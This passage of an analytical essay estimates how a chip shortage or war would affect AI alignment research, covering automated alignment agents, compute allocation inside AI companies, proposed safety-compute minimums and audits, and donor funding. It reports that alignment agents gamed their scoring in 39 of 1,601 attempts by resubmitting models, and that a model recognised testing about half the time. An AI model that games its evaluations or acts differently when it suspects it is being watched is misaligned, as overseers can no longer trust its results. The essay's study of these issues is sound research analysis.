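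Anthropic's remark is therefore still a fair warning about complete understanding, but it isn't a measure of how much compute useful interpretability needs. Explaining more of a model takes more compute, so a shortage would leave researchers explaining less. They can also reuse each other's tools. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which looks for planning inside the open Qwen-3 models, used transcoders (tools that turn a layer's activity into readable features) from earlier work. Researchers could keep using those transcoders during a shortage, but they would need new ones for each new frontier model.

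### AI agents as alignment researchers

In all the work so far, people do the research and use chips to run the experiments. When AI agents do the research, the labour runs on chips too. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes its agent as a system that "turns compute into alignment progress".

Wen and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than the weak one, and 1 means it does as well as if it had been trained on the correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using about 800 agent-hours at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

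That result came from models with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they applied it badly, but also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit quirks of the models and data used to develop them.

A broader August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, covered ten alignment failures that public tests can already measure, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). For each failure, they picked a small open model that clearly had the problem. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on the problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method and write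 it up before seeing any results. After a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single H200 chip, received a score and shared it with the other agents. The rules banned copying answers from a stronger model and using methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The agents improved the models on all ten failures, including on tests they had never seen. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic estimates that the improvements closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score.

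For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years in the field submitted 30 ideas, spending up to eight hours on each. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours of work. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. The size of the gap also depends on whether the agents are compared with the average human proposal or the best one. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the distance to a perfect score and the average human proposal closed 20 percent, but Anthropic says the agents' best method was only 20 percent better than the best human one.

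There are other reasons for caution. The models became worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and the check on general abilities was too coarse to detect the decline. In one run the agents trained against a single test and closed 71 percent of the gap on it, but they made the model worse on one related test and barely better on another. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. The first version of the study was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which describes the result better.

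In one experiment on a near-frontier model, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours trying to fix ten failures in an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8, but the audit covered only those ten failures.

The runs on small models were cheap. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour in fees for using Claude, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960. Training 150 models for half an hour each takes 75 H200-hours, and testing them might take another 75. Leaving out the monitors and the first survey of the literature, the total is perhaps $1,500 per failure, about what Chen and colleagues paid a human researcher for ten hours. Larger models cost more. The researchers ran 12 agents for a week on each of two models, with 32 and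 72 billion parameters, which at the same hourly rate would cost about $8,000 per model before any training.

Nearly all of this money pays for compute, so a team with a quarter of the chips could run only about a quarter of the agents. It would probably still make much more than a quarter of the progress, because many of the agents' attempts add little. Chen and colleagues audited methods from different points in their rankings, using a scale on which lower is safer. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method 5.4 and the winner 5.7. On prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it reads, a mid-ranked method improved the model nearly as much as the winner did. They checked only four methods for each of these two failures and don't consider the matter settled. The agents also repeated each other, and 98 percent of their methods for sycophancy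 used the same basic technique.

People also limit what the agents can achieve. Wen and colleagues think the bottleneck is moving from coming up with ideas and testing them to designing the tests. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper, argues that automated alignment research depends mainly on institutions that can make use of it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that on tasks that are hard to supervise, agents could produce convincing work with errors that neither they nor their human colleagues notice. If so, more chips would let agents write more papers without making AI much safer.

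However, Chen and colleagues expect each result to require more compute over time. An agent can try hundreds of ideas using thirty-minute training runs, but some failures may appear only after an AI system has worked for days, and researchers would need many such runs to see them reliably. They worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

### Cheap work and the sweet lesson

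Some people expect a chip shortage to have little effect on alignment research because most safety work today takes little compute. The published costs support this view, at least for projects run by people. But those costs reflect what researchers could afford, which may be much less than they needed. The consistency study would presumably have included more than one run on its largest models if the budget had allowed, and the task-adaptation paper says that tests on bigger models would help to verify its results. A method that works in small experiments may also fail at a larger scale, as the weak-to-strong method did on Claude Sonnet 4, and finding out requires a larger, more expensive test.

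*The Sweet Lesson*, a forum post, argues that solutions to AI safety should scale with compute. Its title plays on the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods which use growing compute tend to beat hand-crafted ones. For instance, the longer a well-designed debate between AI systems runs, the more confident people should be that the systems are being honest. Longer tests that pit an attacking team against a defending one should likewise give better estimates of the danger. One commenter adds that larger reward models, which score a model's answers during training, are harder to game. Another objects that "scalable" oversight originally meant supervising systems more able than people, which doesn't guarantee that more compute will improve alignment.

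I find the two views easier to reconcile than they look.

*The Sweet Lesson* is mainly about the compute a safety method uses once it is running, whereas the published costs are for discovering and testing methods. A company could discover a good form of debate with little compute and still need a great many chips to run it on every important decision. The post also proposes that theorists work out where a method would end up with unlimited compute, which needs no chips. But the two uses of compute overlap, because researchers can only learn whether a very long debate is more reliable than a short one by running both.

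Expensive compute could also make AI safer without speeding up any research. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* models developers who choose between safety and performance. If the compute that safety requires grows quickly as AI becomes more capable, higher compute prices tend to raise overall safety. This is a benefit of slower AI development, but it doesn't by itself count as buying time for alignment research.

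### Researchers outside the companies

Academics and nonprofits would feel a shortage first. A large AI company keeps the chips it owns or has under long contracts, but a group that rents by the hour pays the new price the next time it runs an experiment. Small projects could still afford the higher price. If rents rose fivefold, the on-off features study would cost $9,000 instead of $1,800, which is still less than two weeks of a researcher's time at $150 an hour. The first round of *No Safe Dose* would cost about $50,000, and many groups would have to drop a project like that. It would be worse if cloud companies had no chips left to rent to small customers.

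Universities were already struggling with these costs. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) says that commercial cloud computing tends to be "prohibitively expensive" for research, and recommends including computing time in grants. Some groups already have such grants. The *AquiLLM* researchers, for example, paid no cloud fees because a grant funded their time on shared academic machines. Those machines would keep running in a shortage, but more groups would apply for the same hours. Government institutes may be able to use public supercomputers, though in a war they would have to compete with military users.

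Outside researchers also depend on access to companies' models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) couldn't give its total compute because much of the work ran through APIs, which are paid connections to models on other people's computers. A company short of chips could raise its API prices or restrict use, and outside groups would have little say. Automated research has the same problem. Anthropic has released the code for its August study, but anyone who runs the agents still needs access to a strong model. American science agencies have begun to arrange API access for researchers through grants, which helps with the fees but wouldn't help if a company had no capacity to sell.

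Outsiders can use open-weight models, which have trailed the best closed ones by only about four months. Nobody can withdraw a model that researchers have already downloaded, and for many questions a model four months behind is good enough. But researchers still need chips to run these models, and the strongest are far larger than the ones used in most of these studies. A group that can run only 8-billion-parameter models is much more than four months behind.

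Researchers also can't learn how a company's own training works by studying an open model. Only Anthropic could test an agent on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, or discover that the weak-to-strong method failed on its production systems. Some behaviour may appear only in the newest and largest models, which matter most for safety.

### A range for the elasticity

Alignment research varies in how much compute it needs, so it is a mistake to treat one class of work as typical of the whole field. Someone who had read only the $88.60 study would put the compute elasticity of alignment research near zero, while someone who had read only Anthropic's 2024 remark would put it at least as high as that of capability research. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* avoids this mistake on the related question of automation by rating five areas of safety research and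 five of capability research separately.

Costs give a starting point for each class. In a standard economic model, if a team divides its budget sensibly, the elasticity of its output with respect to compute equals compute's share of its costs. Suppose that a study occupies one researcher for 500 hours, at $150 an hour. The $1,800 of chips in the on-off features study would then be about 2 percent of the total, and the first round of *No Safe Dose* would be about 12 percent. For AI agents the share is close to 100 percent, before allowing for repeated ideas and human bottlenecks. Cost shares are a poor guide to deep cuts, however, since a team with no chips can't run experiments at all, however cheap they used to be. The ranges here are therefore somewhat higher for the cheap experimental work, and all of them are judgments rather than measurements:

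| Class of work | Published or estimated cost | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual and mathematical | almost no compute | 0 to 0.1 |
| Experiments on small models | about 100 to 2,000 GPU-hours | 0.05 to 0.2 |
| Deliberately misaligned models | about 1,000 GPU-hours | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Frontier-scale interpretability and training | more than the model's own training, for a full list of features | 0.5 to 0.8 |
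| AI agents | about $1,500 to $18,000 per project | 0.5 to 0.9 |

The figure for the whole field depends on how much each class of work contributes to progress. Suppose conceptual work now contributes 20 percent, small experiments 35 percent, misaligned models 20 percent, frontier-scale work 15 percent and agents 10 percent. The weighted average is then about 0.26, with a range of 0.16 to 0.36 if we use the low and high ends of each class's range. If agents came to contribute 50 percent, frontier-scale work 20 percent and the other classes 10 percent each, the average would be about 0.52, with a range of 0.37 to 0.67.

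The compute elasticity of alignment research is therefore plausibly between about 0.15 and 0.7, with a best guess of 0.25 for a shortage that began now and 0.5 for one that began when agents were doing half the work. The estimate depends most on the weights, which should reflect how useful the work is rather than how many papers it produces. If only frontier-scale results will carry over to dangerous systems, the elasticity would be 0.5 or more even today.

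Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, gets a similar number from assumptions rather than measurements. In Gan's economic model of an AI company, half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, for example because staff learn from studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute that goes to safety. Doubling that share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by about a fifth, and for small changes the elasticity is 0.25. Because the formula uses the share rather than the amount of compute, taken literally it implies that a shortage that cut every use of chips in proportion wouldn't slow safety research at all. If the formula is applied to the amount instead, a safety team with a quarter of its chips would work at 75 percent of normal speed.

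At an elasticity of 0.25, the same team would work at 71 percent of normal speed, and at 0.5 it would work at half speed. Capability progress, with an elasticity of 0.78, would fall to 34 percent. So if both lose the same fraction of their compute, alignment research probably slows less, and a shortage buys some time. This advantage shrinks as agents take over the work. It isn't certain even now, because the AI Futures Model's range for the elasticity of capability progress goes down to 0.54. It would also disappear if a company absorbed the shortage mostly by cutting its safety team's compute.

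## How AI companies would divide scarce compute

How much compute alignment research kept in a shortage would depend on decisions inside a few companies, which publish very little about how they divide their chips. The best figure comes from Anthropic, which counted how it used its R&D compute from 13 to 20 July 2026. Safety work took about 6 percent. The category includes alignment, interpretability and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Where AI agents were doing the R&D, the safety share was about 12 percent, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

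These are Anthropic's own numbers, and they cover one company for one week. A single event can distort a figure for such a short period. If a company pauses a large training run, its safety share rises that week even if the safety team does nothing new. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic calls the estimates conservative and warns that compute is an imperfect measure, because some safety research relies more on people than on chips. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to let independent evaluators monitor such figures and expects them to shift if the industry agrees to slow down.

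The 12 percent figure has received less attention than the 6 percent figure, but it matters more in a chip shortage. Together, they imply that safety research at Anthropic relies on agents about twice as heavily as capability research does. A chip shortage also hurts agents' work the most, so Anthropic's alignment research may already be more sensitive to compute than published experiments that use little compute suggest.

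To turn 6 percent of R&D compute into a share of all compute, we need to know how much goes to R&D. Anthropic disclosed its spending in its S-1, the document that an American company files before it sells shares to the public. It spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, at most 27 percent of that went on paying customers and at most 7 percent on free users, which leaves at least 66 percent for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Six percent of 66 is about 4, so safety research probably gets around 4 percent of all Anthropic's compute. (This combines half a year's spending with a week's usage, so it is only approximate.)

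OpenAI seems to divide its compute between research and customers in a similar way. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on R&D and $2 billion on serving users. Only a minority of the R&D compute went into the final training runs of released models. The estimate doesn't separate safety research from other R&D.

Anthropic describes its compute in the S-1 as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" but does not disclose how it divides that compute. The same chip can therefore serve customers in the afternoon and run an alignment experiment at night. Work can't move entirely freely between chips, because Anthropic uses four makes and engineers have to adapt their code to each. Still, the safety team probably has no chips of its own that a shortage would leave untouched.

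Counts of safety papers or staff are easier to find than compute figures, but they are poor guides to how much compute safety research uses. Companies publish much of their safety research and keep their best capability research secret, so counting papers makes safety's share look larger than it is. It also gives a proof that needed no chips the same weight as a study that needed thousands. Headcount is a better measure, but a safety researcher who relies mainly on expertise may use far less compute than a colleague who trains models, and AI agents are making headcount less informative every month. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose tracking, among other things, the share of AI R&D spending that goes to capital rather than labour. They worry that automation may speed up capability research more than safety research, which counts of papers or staff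 would not reveal.

### What companies have done under pressure

OpenAI made the best-known promise about safety compute in July 2023, when it pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a new Superalignment team. The team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, was set up to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people. Within a year both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and had never come close to giving it 20 percent.

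OpenAI's safety team lost out on compute even though the company's total supply was growing very fast at the time. That is a bad sign for how safety teams would fare in a real shortage, though it is one case, and Leike also had broader disagreements with OpenAI's leaders about priorities.

The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it referred to the compute OpenAI had in 2023. A fifth of OpenAI's chips at the end of that year would have been little more than 1 percent of its stock two years later. The pledge might also have covered chips on order, which would have made it larger. In a shortage, however, a fixed number of chips protects a team better than a fixed percentage, because the team keeps all its chips instead of losing compute along with everyone else.

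More recently, AI companies have rationed chips mainly by limiting customers' use. When demand for GPT-5 exceeded OpenAI's capacity in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, published an order of priority: paying ChatGPT users first, then existing business customers, then free users, then new business customers. He didn't include research in the list.

While it was short of chips, Anthropic increased its compute spending on research faster than its spending on customers. The company says in its S-1 that demand has consistently exceeded its compute. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, its spending on serving customers rose 2.3-fold, while its spending on training, research and internal use rose about fivefold and made up roughly 70% of the total increase. Spending on customers grew more slowly partly because Anthropic learned to serve each one with less compute.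 But it could have used the savings to serve more of the people it was turning away, and it mostly used them for research instead.

This is evidence against the common assumption that companies would put paying customers ahead of research in a shortage. But at the time, Anthropic could raise money easily and its stock of chips was still growing. A company that had stopped growing and couldn't find investors would need its customers' money much more.

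Chinese developers may be a better guide to how companies would act in a chip shortage, because American export controls have limited their access to advanced chips since 2022. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, complained that serving customers used up most of his team's resources, while OpenAI could devote enormous amounts of compute to the next generation. Alibaba therefore put customers ahead of research, unlike Anthropic. Lin was talking about research in general, and no good public figure shows how much of its compute Alibaba, DeepSeek or any other leading Chinese developer uses for safety. Different laws and priorities also make it hard to isolate the effect of scarce chips on these companies' safety work.

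There are no public figures for where the idle chips went during the training pauses of summer and autumn 2026, so the pauses are not a direct test of what companies do with chips when training stops. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks that summer, after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. It used the time to tighten security and run more safety tests, according to *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that covers AI risk. Some staff time must therefore have moved towards safety.

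I would not conclude much from the pause even if there were such a figure. OpenAI stopped the run because it was worried about safety, so it spent some of the time on safety. A company that stopped a run because its chips were stuck in Taiwan would not have that reason to work on safety. The extra tests also had limited effect. OpenAI released Astra even though the testers found that it could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and told OpenAI that they couldn't say whether the model was safe.

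### Who would lose most

A company that cut its capability research in a shortage would risk falling behind any rival that didn't. According to 80,000 Hours, a company that holds back for even a week can lose customers, investors and researchers to a competitor with a better model. In 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

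Revenue depends on capability research too. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Anthropic also warned investors that its safety measures could slow its capability gains relative to less careful competitors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads the filing as a plan to have AI automate its own research and a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. A company that believes this will try hard to keep its research agents running.

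Companies would also have a strong reason to use their chips to serve customers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an estimate from May 2026 that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models process and generate, was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. A shortage would widen that gap and raise the price a company could charge for an hour of chip time. Anthropic also needs revenue to cover its compute commitments. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026), these total about $518 billion over a decade, and the company owes roughly 80 percent of that whether or not customers use the capacity.

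On the other hand, a company could protect safety research without giving up much compute. With safety research at 4 percent of its compute, it could leave that share alone and make cuts from the other 96 percent. Much of the research is also useful to the business. Customers want models that follow instructions, and a company that has promised to test its models before release can't easily stop testing them. Long-term alignment research is less protected. Release tests and monitoring have deadlines and people waiting for the results, while research on how to align much more capable systems has neither. A company could therefore keep safety's total share of compute steady and still let its long-term alignment work shrink.

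Some AI leaders care about safety for its own sake. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes and partly accepts an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, claims that his company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Amodei's examples include delaying the release of Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable models. But in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi also discusses a critic's list of decisions that went the other way, including Anthropic's removal of its commitments to slow or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. Good intentions would probably save some safety compute in a shortage, but they are not a reason to assume that the safety share would rise.

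Capability research might still lose more than safety research because its biggest jobs are so large. A frontier training run needs a huge number of chips working together for months, and a company that can't assemble them can't do the run. Many alignment experiments need only one chip for an hour and can fit into gaps between bigger jobs.

Chips from a stalled training run would not necessarily go to safety research. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project (the group behind *AI 2027*), names earning revenue and doing safety research as the two main uses for compute that a slowdown frees. It suggests a legal minimum for each, to boost safety research while companies still earn plenty of revenue. Without such a rule, companies would not have to choose safety. In a shortage, they could also use the chips for capability research that needs smaller runs, such as experiments on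 better algorithms. Most of the missing compute would be chips that never arrived, so companies could not reassign it.

The loss would also differ between companies. Anthropic rents Nvidia capacity from SpaceXAI, a direct competitor, and will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all of it. That is twice what Anthropic spent each month on all its compute in the first half of 2026. After the first months of 2027, either company can end the arrangement on 90 days' notice. If chips became scarce, SpaceXAI might take this capacity back, and Anthropic would then lose far more compute than the industry average. Since Anthropic's safety research uses the same compute, alignment work could suffer even if the world's total compute hardly fell.

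A government at war could override all these choices. The US Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to put government orders first, and AI Futures Project mentions it as a way to control the supply of compute. Officials might take chips to run existing models for military planning, which would leave less for every kind of research. Or they might order the leading company to build better models for the armed forces, in which case capability research could gain chips during a shortage. They would probably want those models to be reliable, so some testing would continue. But officials who need a working system soon would have little use for research on how to align later models.

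### A hundred units, cut to seventy

Suppose an AI company planned to have 100 units of compute and to divide them as Anthropic seems to: 34 for customers (including free users), 62 for capability research and some other internal use, and 4 for safety. A shortage leaves it with 70 units. A company whose compute normally grows fourfold a year would be 30% short of its plan after only about three months without chip deliveries.

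The table tracks the 70 units of compute under different assumptions. Capability research has a compute elasticity of 0.78. Alignment speeds are given as ranges for elasticities from 0.25 to 0.5, on the assumption that alignment research keeps its previous share of safety compute. A shortage that lasts throughout buys time in the rows where alignment research keeps more of its speed than capability research does.

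| What happens to the chips | Customers | Capability | Safety | Capability speed | Alignment speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shortage | 34 | 62 | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Every use loses 30 percent | 23.8 | 43.4 | 2.8 | 76% | 84–91% |
| Customers keep all their chips, research shares the loss | 34 | 33.8 | 2.2 | 62% | 74–86% |
| Safety keeps all its chips, the rest share the loss | 23.4 | 42.6 | 4 | 75% | 100% |
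| Customers keep all their chips, safety loses three-quarters | 34 | 35 | 1 | 64% | 50–71% |
| The company halves customers and safety to shield capability | 17 | 51 | 2 | 86% | 71–84% |
| Chips from a stalled training run go to safety | 34 | 26 | 10 | 51% | 126–158% |
| The military takes 20 units, the rest share the loss | 17 | 31 | 2 | 58% | 71–84% |

An equal cut in compute gives alignment research a modest advantage. If capability research's elasticity is 0.54, the low end of the range, that advantage nearly disappears. Capability research would run at about 82 percent of its normal speed, compared with 84 percent for alignment research that already relied heavily on agents.

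If a company puts customers first in a shortage, both alignment and capability research slow down more than they would under an equal cut, but capability research is slowed the more of the two. Favouring customers can therefore raise the estimate of time bought for alignment, even though the safety team has fewer chips. This is the main reason to think a shortage could help alignment without anyone intending it to. Anthropic's recent accounts are a reason not to rely on this effect, because they show research growing faster than customer service.

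Alignment fares worst when the company protects its capability research. The safety team keeps half its chips in that row, twice as many as when the company takes chips from safety to serve customers, yet this is the only row in which alignment falls behind at both elasticities. Judging whether a shortage buys time therefore requires knowing what happened to capability research at the same company, as well as the safety team's allocation.

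Taking compute from the safety team would speed up capability research very little. If customers keep all their chips, taking more than half of the safety team's remaining compute adds only 1.2 units to capability research and raises its speed from 62 to 64 percent. A company that considered this carefully would probably not bother. But companies rarely make a single, careful decision about 4 percent of their compute. They make many small ones about whose job runs next, and the Superalignment team seems to have lost a lot of those. A shortage could also stop the safety team's planned growth without anyone taking chips away.

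The row with the stalled training run should carry little weight. It depends on the company giving the chips to its safety team, and on that team being able to make good use of two and a half times its planned compute straight away. People would have to design more experiments and check more results, so their time would soon limit the research.

A reasonable central guess is that a 30 percent cut would leave safety research with about 60 percent of its planned compute. That is less than it would keep if the company cut everything equally, and more than if the company spared the compute that serves customers. Safety's share of the company's compute would fall from 4 percent to about 3.4 percent. The plausible range is wide. Safety could keep only a quarter of its planned compute if the company treats it as Fortune's sources described, or all of it if leaders decide that so small a team isn't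 worth cutting. The guess rests on one measured week at one company and a few imperfect precedents.

### Minimum shares and how to check them

Governments could set the division in advance. AI Futures Project proposes that American AI companies use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research whose results they publish. That leaves at most 5 percent for capability research. The group designed these minimums to slow AI development, ideally around the time that AI fully automates software engineering, but they would also apply to whatever chips a company had left in a shortage.

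The 25 percent is a share of all compute, so the right comparison is with Anthropic's 4 percent and not its 6. On 70 units, the rule would give customers 49, published safety research 17.5 and capability research 3.5. Customers and safety researchers would both have more compute than they had planned on before the shortage. Capability research would run at about 11 percent of its planned speed, or 18 percent if the safety research leaks as much benefit to capability as the group assumes in its own modelling. (Both figures stretch the elasticity well beyond the cuts it was meant for.)

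A much smaller minimum could also help. The group suggests starting at about 5 percent for published safety research and raising the figure once the rules work. Five percent of 70 units is 3.5. Safety would get 2.2 units if the company served customers first and spread the loss across research, so the company would have to move only 1.3 units from other uses to meet the minimum.

Guaranteeing customers a minimum share of compute keeps chips away from capability research but doesn't directly help alignment research. The think tank IFP proposes a looser arrangement. Once automated AI research passes a set level of risk, companies would have incentives to move compute and staff from that research to either spreading the benefits of existing AI or making further automation safer, partly by making society more resilient. A company short of revenue would presumably choose to spread the benefits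 of existing AI, and could then satisfy the proposal without giving alignment research any more chips.

Anthropic has discussed reserving resources for safety work and limiting the share that goes to AI research agents, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). A limit on all agents could backfire, because safety research relies on them about twice as heavily as capability research does and would lose a larger proportion of its compute. Any such limit should exempt safety work, but that would require someone to decide what counts as safety work.

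The hardest problem with a safety minimum is distinguishing safety research from capability research. AI Futures Project expects most research to mix the two, and thinks companies will always know more than regulators about how much of each a project contains. A company that needed to reach 25 percent could label any mixed project as safety.

The group proposes checking whether companies publish their work, rather than what the work is for. Companies would have to publish the code and results of everything they ran on the safety compute, apart from exceptions approved in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's design. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors, so it would have little reason to do so. Safety researchers could ask outside auditors to let them withhold more, and the auditors would see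 the full records and make sure any capability advance was published.

However, a company might keep its best models and production code out of its safety experiments for fear of revealing secrets, which would make the published work less relevant to the systems that matter most. AI Futures Project recognises this and isn't sure whether the benefits outweigh this drawback. It sees a serious alternative in having auditors judge directly whether research is about safety and estimate how much the company would gain from any capability insights. Companies could also meet the minimum by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits, which raises the question in Gan's model of who should pay for safety compute.

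Auditors would also have to check the customer minimum. A company could sell access to an outside firm, have that firm use the model to generate training data, and then buy the data back. The compute would count as customer service even though it was used for capability research. AI Futures Project would ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data, and give auditors the kind of access a trusted employee has. It also thinks whistleblower protection might be enough if the penalties were harsh.

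*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes in more detail how such an audit could work. The company first logs every job that runs on its chips, recording the owner, the type of chip and the time used. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit. Staff and AI systems then sort the jobs into capability and non-capability work, and the company estimates how many chips sat idle. Every two weeks or so, it publishes the totals and descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capability projects, chosen at random but with larger projects more likely to be selected. An outside auditor verifies the result.

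Their strict definition of capability work includes anything that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. In their example of a company's disclosure, capability R&D takes 64 percent of compute, other R&D 4 percent and idle chips 7 percent. Under their definition, some of what Anthropic counts as safety work would probably count as capability work, so its published 6 percent might not be comparable with a future audited figure.

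Dean and Larsen think that the basic method would not withstand determined cheating but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, the error is larger than Anthropic's safety share. An audit with that error could easily confirm that a company had cut capability research from 64 percent of its compute to 20 percent, but it couldn't reliably detect a cut in safety research from 4 percent to 2 percent, which is the kind of change a shortage would be likely to cause. A minimum safety share of 25 percent would be much easier to verify than one of 5 percent.

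None of these rules would be easy to introduce after a war had started. Auditors need to agree on definitions and learn how each company's systems work, so AI Futures Project recommends trial runs now. For the trial, it favours requiring companies to spend a minimum of 5 to 20 percent of their compute on published safety research. War would also make publication much harder to defend. The group already worries that Chinese companies would benefit if American ones published all their research, which is why its domestic proposal covers only safety. During a conflict over Taiwan, officials might well classify safety research too, and auditors would again have to judge for themselves whether each project was about safety.

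## What a war would do to safety researchers and their funding

The cause of a chip shortage would affect how many people and how much money alignment research lost. After an earthquake in Taiwan, a factory accident or a trade embargo, safety researchers in San Francisco and London could keep working. Technology shares would probably fall, so some donors would have less to give, but governments would have little new reason to recruit AI researchers or classify their work. In a war, governments would have strong reasons to do both. A blockade without fighting would fall somewhere in between, because governments would still prepare for war.

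### A small field with a few large donors

By a rough count, 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. Of these, 600 did technical research and 500 did policy and other non-technical work. The technical researchers matter most to how useful extra time would be, because they make most of the alignment progress.

AI companies pay many of these researchers themselves. Most of the rest depend on a handful of donors. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which a platform for charitable grants compiles, covers 13 funders, including these five:

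| Funder | Donations in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | mainly Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million | a large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | wealthy donors whom it advises |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million | more than a dozen donors, none of them AI companies or their staff |
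| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | the investor Jaan Tallinn, joined in 2026 by Moskovitz |
| All 13 funders | about $570 million | about $1.85 billion | |

The totals are approximate. Some money appears twice because funders give through one another, and Coefficient's $1 billion also covers catastrophic risks other than AI. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, gives a similar estimate of $250 to $600 million a year for Western AI safety philanthropy.

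Coefficient supplied about 70 percent of the 2025 total, and Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation together should supply about two-thirds in 2026. Coefficient's giving to technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). A war would threaten both funding and talent, which the letter describes as the main limits on technical progress by early 2025, when researchers had enough promising directions to pursue.

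Donors also support the companies' safety teams indirectly, by funding the training of researchers. In 2019 Coefficient gave $250,000 to a student project that became MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. MATS now trains several groups a year, each of about 100 people, and its graduates make up a meaningful share of the safety staff at some of the biggest AI companies. If donors cut funding for training, those companies would find fewer recruits a year or two later.

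### Donors with less to give

The fortunes behind this money depend heavily on technology companies. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth comes from its stake in a company that can't carry out its plans without new chips. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, now Meta, which is one of the largest buyers of AI hardware. A war over Taiwan could therefore reduce chip supplies and donations at the same time. The loss of donations would depend on how much wealth donors had already moved out of technology shares.

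Coefficient sometimes invests in AI companies, but by default it and its main partner give those shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, to keep their AI policy work free of any financial interest. A fall in the price of those shares would therefore reduce funding for malaria prevention rather than for AI safety.

Future donations are more at risk. ChinaTalk predicts that Western AI safety philanthropy will pass $1 billion by next year, after Anthropic and OpenAI go public and make many of their staff rich. If war broke out before those staff could sell their shares, much of that money might never arrive.

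If Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation each gave only half of what Manifund expects for 2026, the expected total from the 13 funders would fall by $625 million, or about a third. The remaining $1.2 billion would still be twice what the 13 gave in 2025. A market crash is therefore more likely to stop the field growing than to shrink it. The missing growth still counts as a loss, because the break-even rule compares the shortage with a world in which the field kept growing.

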